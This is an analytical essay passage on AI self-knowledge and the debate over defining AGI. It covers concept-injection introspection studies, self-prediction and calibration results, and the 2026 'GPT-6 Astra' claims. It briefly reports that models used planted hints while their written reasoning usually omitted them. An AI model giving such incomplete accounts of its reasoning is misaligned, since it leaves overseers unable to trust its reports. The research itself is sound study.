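The design rules out several kinds of guessing. A model that always said yes would give false alarms when there was no injection, and one that guessed at random would rarely name the right one of 50 concepts. A model that inferred the injection from noticing that it kept writing about bread would fail because it had already written the word. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no. The model didn't say yes more often, so the injections weren't simply making it more agreeable.

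Most trials still failed. After an injection of "ocean", the model once denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. It did even worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it was aware of the injection.

Another of these experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as if it had been the model's own reply, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model apparently uses its earlier internal state to judge whether it meant to say something, and a planted state can mislead it.

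### How well does the result hold up?

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. In 75% of such cases, Qwen3-235B guessed "apple". Neither model named the correct concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, since the models seem to detect something unusual and then make up what it was.

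Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, investigated where the ability comes from. They found that it appears during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this stage, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought about as often when there was none as when there was one. Post-training eliminated the false alarms, but the model then also missed most real injections. Macar and colleagues suspected that it had learned to deny having thoughts. They removed the pattern of activations associated with refusing requests, and its detection rate rose about sixfold:

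| Model | Said yes after an injection | Said yes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, after post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, with refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The Qwen and Llama figures are for the layer with the most detections and exclude incoherent answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the Gemma figures.

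The prompt also affects how well a model detects injections. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that models may notice only that something is odd. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but included a statement in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed the usual test often classified these trials as injected thoughts. Even when the models were allowed to answer that the prompt was responsible, they didn't reliably tell the two situations apart. A simple detector for unusually large activations could also pass the usual test.

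There are other signs that the models' answers are unreliable. Lederman and Mahowald found that, at one setting, injections led Qwen to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to these, so a tendency to agree may explain part of the effect but not all of it.

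Noticing that something is odd is still a crude form of self-knowledge. Someone who feels ill knows something about her body, even if she can't tell whether the cause is a virus or spoiled food. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, but they object that passing the test doesn't show that such monitoring happens. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets a harder task, in which the model must identify where an alteration occurred as well as whether there was one, while the visible text stays the same. A general sense of oddness would not be enough to locate the alteration.

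Some models show no ability to report changes to their own computation. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight models with up to 15 billion parameters, altering part of the computation in some runs and nothing in others. Someone given one run of each kind, and only the model's reports to tell them apart, would be right 50.07% of the time, which is no better than chance.

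The models did contain the information. In two of them, a simple classifier that read the activations directly could distinguish altered from unaltered runs with 75% and 96% accuracy. At the last layer before the answer, the classifier made no errors. A model that Ferrara trained to report such changes got all 200 test trials right.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar result for an implanted pain state. The state changes a model's behaviour, and a model can be trained to name it without error. Without that training, a model reports the state at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched control trials. The case of P.S. is a rough parallel, because half of his brain had seen the snow but the half that was speaking had not.

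Ferrara's result shows that having information about oneself is different from being able to report it. It doesn't contradict the successes in other models, which were all larger.

### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

Researchers can also test self-knowledge without altering a model's activations. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own behaviour. For example, they gave a model the start of a sentence and asked what the second character of its completion would be, or asked whether it would continue a number sequence with an odd or an even number. They then gave the model the actual task and compared its behaviour with its prediction.

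A model's correct predictions of its own behaviour are weak evidence that it knows itself. If a model picks even numbers 80% of the time, it can score 80% by always predicting "even". Binder and colleagues therefore trained both the model and a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Both could learn the first model's habits from the examples, but only the first could also draw on the internal workings that produced them.

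Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed accordingly, even though this training included no predictions. But earlier training had raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself only from 33% to 49%, and models were poor at predicting their behaviour on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story.

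A model could predict its own behavior by partly running through the task and checking the result. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, meaning access that outsiders lack, but say it need not involve any representation of the model's own thinking. People do something similar when they imagine a menu to predict what they will order. This method would count as self-prediction even if it isn't introspection in the strong sense.

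The advantage also disappears in some tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which Song and colleagues compared models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that similarity between models largely explained any apparent advantage. Two models with similar training may predict each other well without introspection.

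Some tests that seem to require access to internal states can be passed without it. In one test, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could predict the labels equally well from the input words alone.

Models also give unreliable reports of what influenced their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers planted hints in a prompt, models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned this in only a minority of cases. People can make the same omission. Nisbett and Wilson had students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. The students could still remember the pairs, but they tended to give other reasons for their answer, such as "My mother uses Tide."

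### Does a model know when it is right?

A model's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. When its confidence is 80%, about 80% of its answers should be correct. But calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right. If its confidence is 60% on every question, it is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell which answers to check. Now suppose its confidence is 90% on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right. It is still perfectly calibrated, and users can now tell where the mistakes are likely to be.

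Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Further training can make calibration worse. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy on a set of exam questions rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points after post-training.

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. In 2025 OpenAI published results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

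| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The second model answered fewer than half of the questions but got almost as many right as the first. If it knew roughly as much as the first and had declined questions at random, it would have got only about 12% right. It was therefore fairly good at recognising questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI argues that tests which count only right answers encourage models to guess.

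This ability doesn't require introspection. A question about the mayor of a small village a century ago is hard for almost anyone, so a model could learn to doubt its answer from the question alone. But confidence sometimes reflects a model's internal state. One model that Ferrara tested always gave the same answer when asked whether its computation had changed, but it tended to be less confident when the computation had changed. Comparing its confidence in an altered run and an unaltered one would identify the altered run about 65% of the time.

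### How much self-knowledge does intelligence need?

The case for some self-monitoring is that every finite system makes mistakes. Macar and colleagues point out that people's sense that "something feels off" helps them correct errors. This matters most in long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. A system that never catches its errors succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. One that corrects nine errors out of ten succeeds with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%.

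A system also has to recognise what it doesn't know, or it can't tell when to look something up, ask for help or leave a task to someone else. A doctor who is equally sure of every diagnosis will give the wrong treatment to some patients she could have sent to a specialist.

But much of this monitoring doesn't require looking inward. A student can put her solution back into an equation and see that it doesn't work. Programmers and language models can both test the programs they write. An outside record can even reveal one's own weaknesses. Someone who has missed three trains this month can conclude that she underestimates how long it takes to reach the station.

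Reasoning can also remain good when self-knowledge fails. Maier's participants solved the cord problem without knowing what had helped them. Babinski's patient kept most of her mental abilities but didn't seem to know that she was paralysed. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add two numbers correctly but misdescribe how it had done so. *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn's review of the psychological research, includes perception and motor learning among the processes largely inaccessible to consciousness, yet people can still recognise a friend or ride a bicycle.

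These cases show that intelligence is possible despite large gaps in self-knowledge, but not that it is possible without any self-monitoring. Maier's participants could tell which attempts had failed, so they knew when to try something else. Gaps can also cause serious trouble in the activities they affect. For example, a patient who doesn't know her leg is paralysed may try to walk and fall.

The experiments on language models measure self-knowledge but don't test how much it helps the models solve problems. A more direct test would be to train a model to report its internal states more accurately and then check whether it solves more problems.

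The evidence is strongest for the value of knowing roughly how reliable one is, meaning which answers to doubt, which tasks are too hard, and when something has gone wrong. This knowledge can help even when it is far from complete. In the 100-step task, catching only half of the errors would raise the chance of success from 37% to 61%.

Knowing the causes of one's choices helps correct a bias. A shopper who knew that she favoured whatever was on the right could re-examine the stockings in a different order. But people make many good decisions without such knowledge. There is even less evidence that a system needs access to its detailed internal workings, since nobody can feel their individual neurons firing. The "reasonable degree of self-understanding" that Goertzel and Pennachin ask for therefore fits the evidence much better than complete self-awareness.

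## If people are limited too, do the requirements fail?

One person can learn only a small part of what there is to know, and people are often wrong about why they act. According to the human-limits objection, general intelligence therefore can't require unlimited learning or complete self-awareness. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) used a related argument to defend the idea that machines could think.

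Turing's critics pointed to the logical limits of machines. Suppose an interrogator describes a machine to a computer and asks whether that machine will ever answer yes to any question. Every computer, even one with unlimited memory, will answer some such questions wrongly or not at all. The critics took this as a sign that the human mind is superior, and Lucas later argued this in more detail.

Turing replied that critics of machine intelligence had claimed "without any sort of proof" that the human intellect doesn't have the limits that machines have. He understood why people feel superior when a machine gives a wrong answer, but thought they gave too many wrong answers themselves to be very pleased about it. Outdoing one machine also doesn't mean outdoing all of them, since another may answer the same question correctly.

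Turing could answer his critics by pointing out that they had assumed people aren't limited, without having to show that people are. The human-limits objection is a stronger claim, so it needs two premises: that people are generally intelligent, and that they don't meet the requirement.

### The argument today

In February 2026 Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the case in a comment in Nature. According to Johnson, they list four things that general intelligence doesn't require: perfect performance, mastery of every task, a human way of thinking, and superhuman abilities. Few people know even their own field perfectly, and nobody can control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. Chen and his colleagues also complain that industry leaders demand perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries from AI, which nobody demands of an individual person.

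The word "individual" matters here, because humanity as a whole can do far more than any one person. No one who ever lived would meet a standard based on everything humans have achieved.

Yudkowsky likewise distinguishes general intelligence from perfect intelligence. He thinks we need to explain why humans can learn so many more kinds of things than chimpanzees. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

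Yudkowsky also explains why no mind could solve every problem. A hash function turns a text into a string of characters, and a secure one makes it practically impossible to recover the text from the string. Someone could pick a long random text, compute its hash, and store both in a tiny program. The program could then output the text when given the hash, while a superintelligence that couldn't look inside the program would have no practical way to find the text. Yudkowsky warns against concluding from such cases that there is nothing special about the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

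The human-limits objection is valid, so its critics have to deny a premise or reinterpret the requirement.

### Are people generally intelligent at all?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021) that people are not general intelligences. He imagines a company that invites people to test its new human-level AI. The AI can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and the company explains that most people can't either.

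Yampolskiy counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything another agent can learn. People fail this test because programs can do things that no unaided person is likely to learn, such as working out a password from the sound of typing or predicting from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes. He also suggests looking for tasks that would take a person more than 120 years to learn but a computer only seconds.

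Learning an arbitrary rule for a questionnaire with 35 yes/no questions would be one such task. A computer can copy the rule in seconds, but a person taking in 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day would need about 163 years.

The objection assumes that humans have general intelligence. If Yampolskiy is right, that assumption is false, and a requirement that no human meets could still be correct. The same follows if LeCun is right that human generality is an illusion.

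But Yampolskiy's test is too hard for machines as well. However much memory a computer has, another could have more and store a longer rule. He partly avoids this problem by restricting AGI to what an agent can learn efficiently, which excludes giant tables. But Legg's construction still applies. For any program that learns from data alone, there is a sequence that it always predicts wrongly, and a second program can predict that sequence by running the first and reversing its guesses. Yampolskiy thinks an AI could escape the no-free-lunch theorem by choosing among many algorithms, but there is also a sequence that the program making the choice always predicts wrongly.

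Therefore, no computer that learns from data alone could be generally intelligent by this definition. This suggests a version of the objection that doesn't mention people: a requirement that no possible machine can meet is useless for deciding which machines are generally intelligent. One can still keep the definition and conclude that general intelligence doesn't exist, as LeCun did in a 2020 remark that Yampolskiy quotes.

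A 2014 forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, has the same problem. Its author thinks humans are "very far from being general intelligences", partly because they would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated program picked at random will do. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict that, and that people have specialised in hundreds or thousands of fields they didn't evolve for, such as chemical engineering. The author agreed that humans are extremely successful, but suggested that a little understanding and planning may be enough to achieve a lot.

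### Can a limited learner have no ceiling?

Turing noted that most real computers have a finite store, but that one can imagine a computer whose owners keep adding memory. At any moment it would have used only a finite amount, but there would be no maximum to how much it could eventually use. If human learning is like this, people have always learned a finite amount, but there is no fixed limit to how much they can learn. They would then meet the weaker form of the learning requirement, as Deutsch believes they do.

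Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, defends a similar view in an essay on AI safety. The argument has three steps:

1. People can imagine and model any mathematical object. They cope with complicated ones by grouping the parts, so that a series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market.
2. Mathematics can describe everything in the world.
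3. People can therefore understand any system. Some systems may not fit into a human brain, but pen and paper can help, and this is only "a quantitative limitation".

In the discussion below the essay, Ruthenis adds that a general intelligence must be able to plan with any new idea as soon as it has formed the idea. A person who hears the rules of an unfamiliar game can work out some good strategies before playing. On this view, an animal has to try a new fruit to find out whether it is good.

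Ruthenis also offers as evidence that people always seem able to work out what an animal is doing and why it succeeds. If humans lacked true generality, Ruthenis argues, we would expect octopuses to regularly succeed at things by methods people could never understand.

Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that even a computer with a single instruction can have the ability to run any program, so people's ability to do so can't explain what is special about them. The same commenter thought that language and culture could explain the difference, because they let people accumulate better ideas. Another argued that conscious thought, the flexible part of the mind, can reliably follow only tens of steps of a program.

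That second commenter also thought that instincts overriding reason should count against human generality. Ruthenis attributes such failures to the wider mind, not to general intelligence. Ruthenis illustrates this with an AI that can rewrite any part of itself and an overseer that deletes the AI's module for perfect Python programming whenever the AI creates one. The combined system is less general than the AI alone, although the AI has lost no underlying ability. Ruthenis therefore thinks it is largely a matter of wording whether such a self-rewriting AI would be "more general" than people, as Yudkowsky says it would be.

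The essay's third step doesn't follow from the other two. Anyone with a pen can write any possible sentence, including one that describes a cure for a disease, but this doesn't mean they can find the cure. The octopus evidence is also weak. If human abilities cover everything an octopus can do, that shows only that people have a higher limit than octopuses, not that they have no limit. And if Ruthenis can blame every human failure on the wider mind, no failure could count as evidence that the core isn't general.

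People are generally intelligent even though their learning is limited, so general intelligence can't require the ability to learn everything. It could still require learning without a fixed ceiling, because nobody has shown that people have a limit that can't move.

Allowing for extra memory doesn't help anyone who wants to exclude machines, since engineers can add memory to a computer more easily than to a brain. It doesn't make complete self-awareness possible either. Wolpert's proof applies to devices of any size, so a device with more memory still can't correctly answer yes or no to every question about itself.

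### Could the requirements be ideals?

If unlimited learning and complete self-awareness are aims, the fact that people fall short is no objection to them. A hospital may aim to cure every patient. No hospital succeeds, but that doesn't make the aim mistaken, and a hospital that falls short is still a hospital. Goertzel and Pennachin treat universal intelligence as this kind of aim.

This is a reasonable position, but it changes the claim from "general intelligence requires unlimited learning" to something like "the more a system can learn, the more intelligent it is". Under the second claim, falling short of the ideal doesn't disqualify a person or a machine from being generally intelligent.

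An ideal is also hard to use without a way of telling which system is closer to it. Suppose that each year one learner forgets half of what it knows and then learns 100 new subjects. It knows 100 subjects after one year, 150 after two and 175 after three, but it will never reach 200. Another learner picks up only 10 subjects a year but forgets none, so it reaches 200 after 20 years and continues to improve. The forgetful learner is far ahead after five years but far behind after forty. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends the broader view that general intelligence is an ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and that any attempt to reduce it to a single quantity will be arbitrary.

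Another problem with complete self-awareness as an ideal is that, beyond some point, more self-knowledge may make a system less capable. Self-monitoring takes time and computation that the system could use for its task. Someone giving a speech should notice that the audience looks confused, but she will probably speak worse if she also tracks every movement of her tongue.

### If perfection isn't required, how much is enough?

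The human-limits objection can show that general intelligence doesn't require unlimited learning or complete self-awareness, but it can't show that a particular machine has enough of either. Similarly, a good runner doesn't have to run a mile in three minutes, since nobody can, but that doesn't make someone who takes twenty minutes a good runner.

Besides raising the objection, Chen and his colleagues judge machines by three levels of evidence, according to Johnson. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the next includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people achieve. They concluded that leading models had reached the first two levels. In a separate 2025 study at their university, judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

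They do use the objection to answer critics who point out that models make things up, saying that people have false memories too and are still intelligent. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a general intelligence never makes such mistakes, but it doesn't settle whether a particular model makes too many. On OpenAI's test of short factual questions, for example, one model was wrong almost three times as often as a second. The comparison with people applies equally to both, even though the second model is much more trustworthy.

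The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that even impressive performance on individual tasks isn't sufficient evidence of general intelligence. He is right about any single task. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* agrees that an excellent IQ score doesn't establish broad abilities, but adds that failing at something obvious doesn't disprove them. Marcus's point becomes weaker as the tasks become more varied and a system's developers are less able to prepare it for them. People also judge each other's intelligence from performance.

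In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) thinks the comparison with people is unfair for another reason. The concept of intelligence comes from humans, and there is no rival explanation of their behaviour. But engineers built language models to predict text, and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism explains what the models do without crediting them with intelligence. He would accept a claim of AGI only if the known mechanism couldn't fully account for a system's behaviour.

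This standard is strange, because people would not stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem, any more than knowing that neurons fire explains how someone plays chess. Vannacci is right that humans are the original example of intelligence, but this supports the human-limits objection, which assumes that humans are intelligent.

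*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) takes the appeal to human limits much further, arguing that human intelligence consists mostly of brittle expertise in particular fields. It concludes that a collection of millions of specialised modules, such as one for diagnosing eye diseases and another for reading legal documents, would also be a general intelligence. The paper argues that denying this would "exclude most human achievement from the category of intelligence".

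That confuses an achievement with the ability behind it. An eye specialist's knowledge may be narrow and brittle, but she learned it herself, and she could have become a lawyer instead. The collection would match her only if it could also build new modules for new kinds of problems.

### One standard for four cases

The fairest way to use human limits is to apply the same standard to people and machines. The table does this for an ordinary adult, a person with severe amnesia like Molaison's, a chess program with fixed rules, and a current language model. It lists the strong form of each requirement first, followed by weaker forms.

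| Requirement | Adult | Person with amnesia | Chess program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning** | | | | |
| Can learn everything | No | No | No | No |
| Can learn many kinds of new task in one sitting | Yes | Yes, if nothing interrupts | No | Yes |
| Keeps what it learned for a month, without notes | Yes | A few skills | No | No |
| Keeps it for a month, with notes | Yes | Perhaps | No | Yes, if notes can convey it |
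| **Self-knowledge** | | | | |
| Can answer every question about itself | No | No | No | No |
| Can often tell which of its answers to doubt | Yes | Probably | No | Often |

The last entry for language models is based on what they do, such as declining questions they would probably get wrong, and not on how they describe themselves. *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* points out that such descriptions may be invented.

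All four fail both strong requirements. Even someone who doubts that people are generally intelligent has a reason to reject these requirements, because they put an ordinary adult in the same category as a chess program and so can't be used to tell general from narrow intelligence.

The weaker requirements separate the chess program from the adult. How they apply to the language model and the person with amnesia depends mostly on memory. Someone who denies that language models are generally intelligent because they don't retain what they learn has to either say much the same about the person with amnesia or explain the difference.

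If notes count for the model, they should also count for the person. The model's software finds the relevant notes for it, so a fair comparison would give the person an assistant who hands him the right page when he needs it. With that help he might remember appointments and instructions, but he would still have trouble with anything that takes more pages than he can keep in mind at once.

The results also depend on requiring retention for a month. If the requirement were an hour, a model could pass without notes as long as the conversation still fit in its context window, while the person with amnesia would usually fail. An employer who needs someone for a year-long project has good reason to require a month or more, but a customer who wants help with a tax form this afternoon does not.

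## Is the disagreement about facts or about a word?

Two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent, because one has a stricter standard than the other. An argument in September 2026 shows how much of the dispute comes from this difference.

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was not unreasonable to feel "we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's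 *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports instead that Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, but the wording it gives, "systems generally smarter than humans", isn't the charter's. Brockman was less precise in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that people have their own definitions and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting how people will use the word "AGI" as much as making a claim about a model.

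### Astra and the proposed tests

Since nobody had named a test, the AGI Society judged Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Astra did very well on some recent ones. It scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the setup. OpenAI also reported scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer.

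There was less evidence from older tests. The society could cite only earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain. Astra had no direct results on some other proposed measures.

Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several systems aren't necessarily Astra's.

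In his reply to Huang, Marcus cited ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They would take success at eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) describes the tasks as things a well-educated adult can do and gives three examples: laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Most well-educated adults can do the first and many the second, but hardly any can do the third. Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI.

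The list is more convincing as a sufficient condition for general intelligence than as a necessary one. It would be odd to call a system narrow if it could do eight such different things. But if many ordinary adults would also score below eight, failing doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. Yet Roytburg treats the list as a necessary condition, quoting the economist Basil Halperin's view that by this sort of standard AGI has "absolutely" not arrived.

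### Several verdicts on one model

In September, for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser asked several researchers what AGI means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks it arrived years before Astra. He distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. He considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Developers trained these models only to predict the next word, but doing that well takes a lot of knowledge about the world, and people could then ask the models to do an open-ended range of things.

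Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, says a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to train on the whole internet. He thinks it would be more compact than a human and have read far less, yet still learn and reason much better. If general intelligence required this, no human would qualify, because the standard is set above human ability. Bach's view is more plausible as a description of what good engineering could achieve.

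Ben Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark, and he objects to limits on how current models learn. LeCun calls human generality an illusion and rejects the word "general" for both people and machines. So does the psychologist Alison Gopnik, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (about 2024). She argues that mental abilities can interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are bad at long-term planning.

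| Who | Are current models AGI? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Yes, for years | Handling an open-ended range of requests |
| Forrester | Yes, barely | Its own published definition |
| Bach | No | Learning and reasoning well from much less data |
| Goertzel | No | Creativity and learning |
| LeCun | No, and neither are people | Whether anything is general |

If all of them had a complete and accurate list of what Astra can do, what it can't, and what each task costs, some arguments would end at once. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The list would show whether he is right. Goertzel would find out whether other users get ideas from Astra that they could never have had themselves.

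More facts probably wouldn't settle the disagreement between Agüera y Arcas and Bach, because they already seem to agree on the relevant ones. Both know that language models learned from enormous amounts of text, and neither denies that people can ask them for almost anything. Agüera y Arcas thinks this range of requests is enough for general intelligence, while Bach also considers how efficiently the system learns. More facts wouldn't change LeCun's mind either, since he already accepts that people can do a great many things.

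Other disagreements would survive for the better reason that the list doesn't cover them. One is about how Astra works. People who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, but Agüera y Arcas believes that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. He could be wrong about that whatever anyone means by AGI. The list also doesn't cover what companies should do next. The Next Web reports that on the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay warning that companies shouldn't keep scaling up their models as fast as possible for much longer, because none has good enough methods for aligning and monitoring them. His disagreement with anyone who wants to continue at full speed is serious, and it doesn't depend on what to call Astra.

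### Economic definitions and a contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition mentions neither learning nor self-knowledge. A system that never learned anything new would qualify for as long as it did most jobs better than people.

The definition also makes AGI depend on the economy. A program that could do all office work but no farm work might qualify in a rich country today, but it would not have qualified in 1800, when most people farmed. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra.

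Halperin looks for the economic effects directly. By his rule of thumb, each percentage point that investors expect AI to add to annual growth should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation) by about one point. Real rates have risen by 3 or 4 points since 2021, partly because of spending by big technology companies, but Astra's release hardly moved them. Rates are evidence of what investors expect, and investors could be wrong. But people can use them to argue about the economic effects of AI without first deciding what AGI is.

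For years, a lot of money depended on how "AGI" was defined. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, starts in 2019, when Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology, but the definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to determine when that had happened. Under a later agreement, AGI would reportedly be achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

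This profit test is absurd as a description of general intelligence. A program that only traded shares could pass it, and no human being ever has. But it is a much better contract term than the charter's definition, because accountants can check profits.

In October 2025 the two companies replaced this arrangement with a panel of independent experts, who would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. OpenAI therefore had a reason to prefer a definition that was easy to meet, and Microsoft had a reason to prefer a stricter one. The contract changed again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap, and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead.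 When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, his remark could no longer affect Microsoft's rights or OpenAI's payments.

### Levels instead of a line

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to avoid a single threshold for AGI. Their *Levels of AGI* separates narrow systems from general ones and grades performance on six levels: "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". They rated ChatGPT and Gemini as emerging AGI, meaning about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, at a wide range of non-physical tasks. These tasks include learning new skills, so the scheme requires some learning.

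If AGI comes in levels, Agüera y Arcas and a sceptic can both be partly right, since a system can be general and still not very good. But Morris and her colleagues didn't say which tasks count or how many a system must be able to do before it stops being narrow. People who disagreed about what counts as AGI can therefore disagree about what counts as general instead.

### Who gains from which definition?

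Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026 and sells the chips that Astra runs on, so Huang has an obvious interest in good news about Astra. His definition of AGI also seems to have changed. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here, using the ability to create a billion-dollar company as the test. In September he didn't mention that test. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day, so if he hoped to raise the share price, he didn't succeed.

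An easy definition of AGI brings OpenAI publicity, but it may also attract regulation. Some government policies refer to AGI, and Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all definitions of the term. A company that advertises its product as AGI may want a stricter definition when a law applies. Lawmakers can avoid much of this trouble by naming the abilities that worry them.

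Critics have interests too. Marcus has a stake in how people judge the ten tasks because they are part of a bet. Researchers working on alternatives to language models have a reason to favour definitions that language models don't meet. This is a good reason not to let any one interested party choose the standard alone, though it doesn't show that anyone's definition is wrong.

### Why the argument may not end

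The philosopher W. B. Gallie proposed in 1956 that some concepts, such as democracy, are "essentially contested". To call a country democratic is partly to praise it, and democracy has several ingredients, such as elections, equality and public participation. People who agree about how a country works can still disagree about how democratic it is, with good arguments on each side, because they weigh these ingredients differently.

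*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies this idea to AGI. Intelligence is also a term of praise with several ingredients, and the rival parties know that others use it differently. Gallie also required the parties to agree on an original example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets this condition. Human beings are the obvious candidate, but LeCun would reject them, so AGI does not fit Gallie's account perfectly.

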